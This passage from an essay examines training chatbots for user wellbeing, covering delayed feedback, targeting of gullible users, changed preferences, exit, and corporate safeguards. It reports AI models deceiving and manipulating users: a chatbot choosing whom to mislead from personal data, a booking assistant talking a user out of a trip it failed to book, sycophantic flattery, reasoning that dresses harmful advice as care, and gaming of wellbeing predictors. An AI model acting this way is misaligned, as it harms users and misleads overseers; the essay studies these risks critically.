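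Companies can also run much larger experiments than governments. In the earlier gambling example, a survey needed about 1.7 million people to detect a tiny change in life satisfaction. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI could run a test of that size on about one in 300 of them. Getting users to answer the surveys would be harder. In the experiment with social media feeds, 16,823 people completed the first survey and only 3,739 completed the last.

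The bigger difficulty is delay, because a user can give a thumbs-up in seconds but may take months to regret leaving her husband on a chatbot's advice. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose asking consenting users days or weeks later how things turned out. They also suggest training a model to predict the outcome of a conversation while it is still going on. That would give faster feedback, but the chatbot would then be maximizing a prediction of wellbeing, which it could learn to exploit as it exploits ratings.

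Data about individuals could also help an AI system target people who are easy to mislead. A minister who knows only that average life satisfaction is 7.5 can't tell which citizens are gullible, and has to offer them all much the same policy. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot used personal details to decide whom to mislead. Real models also flatter users more when given personal details. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

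The case for putting misery first therefore applies strongly here. An average can hide severe harm to the 2% of users who are most easily influenced, so a company should look separately at the effects on its most vulnerable users.

### Changing what people want

The objection about engineered contentment also becomes stronger. A government that wanted to lower people's aspirations would need a propaganda campaign, while a chatbot that gives someone daily advice can do it in conversation. The simulated booking assistant did something close to this when it learned to respond to a failed booking by asking whether the user really wanted to go. A user who agreed to stay at home would be like Elster's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. She might be satisfied and rate the assistant highly, even though it had failed to book her trip.

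Some evidence suggests that real people change their minds too. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes experiments by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot about a conflict, people were surer that they were right and less willing to apologize. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. This change in how people judge their own conduct could make them more satisfied with themselves while damaging their friendships.

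Sumner's requirement that happiness be informed and autonomous would rule out both the hidden booking error and the flattery, but not a chatbot that helped someone give up a hopeless ambition by showing her good evidence. A satisfaction score can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to read the conversations. Reading the model's own reasoning may not help. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning, the reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing.

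### Can users simply leave?

People can close an app more easily than they can leave a country whose government manipulates them. This weakens the objection about paternalism, especially if a company offers wellbeing advice only to those who ask for it. But being able to leave protects people much less against flattery. In the Stanford experiments, people trusted the flattering chatbot more and wanted to use it again, so competition could reward the company whose chatbot flatters best. Some users had also come to depend on GPT-4o, according to Yang and colleagues.

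Companies have their own aims, as Frey and Stutzer's politicians do. Anderson and colleagues point out that a company can profit from keeping people talking when they would be better off stopping. The conflict is only partial. Facebook told investors in 2018 that changes to its video recommendations had cut the time people spent on the site by about 5%. When YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by half a percent, but within three months it was higher than before. But both companies chose how much of their users' time to give up, and neither had to show that its users were happier.

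Companies can often reverse a mistake faster than governments can. OpenAI undid its mistake in about a day, while a government that had reorganized its schools to raise happiness would need years. But fast reversal helps only if someone notices the harm, and harm to a small minority could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Whose idea of flourishing?

Liberal neutrality limits what a state may do with its power over everyone, so it doesn't apply directly to a private company. A church can offer a chatbot that promotes its faith, and people who disagree can use another. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) names its standard in its title.

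The objection has more force against a general-purpose chatbot. An atheist who is content with her life might deny that faith and spirituality are part of flourishing, and she would have reason to complain if a company quietly trained its chatbot to score well on that dimension. OpenAI accepted in 2025 that a single default personality can't suit hundreds of millions of people in every culture.

### Which safeguards have companies tried?

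In April 2025, OpenAI had user ratings, automated tests and expert testers, but only the experts gave a warning. Having several measures didn't help because the company relied on the favourable ones. It has since said that it will block a release over bad behaviour even when the numbers look good. Measures that can move in opposite directions, such as flattery and coldness, are the most useful because a company will notice if it improves one by making the other worse.

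Outsiders can sometimes measure a platform's effects on wellbeing themselves, as Stray and colleagues did by testing new feeds through a browser extension. But the researchers could alter only what people saw on desktop computers, and they had to recruit and survey their own participants. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each version of a chatbot optimizes, so that auditors can check its behaviour against that goal. Auditors would also need tests that the developer hasn't trained on, because of Goodhart's law. Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to train on their benchmark for this reason.

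**User control.** Anderson and colleagues would let people choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that works through problems with them and a coach that challenges them. Users could overrule the coach or switch it off. This answers much of the worry about paternalism. The tests of different instructions also suggest that models can change their manner a great deal on request. But the people most at risk from flattery may be the least likely to choose a coach. Stray also expects most users to leave most settings alone, so the company's default will still determine how the system treats them.
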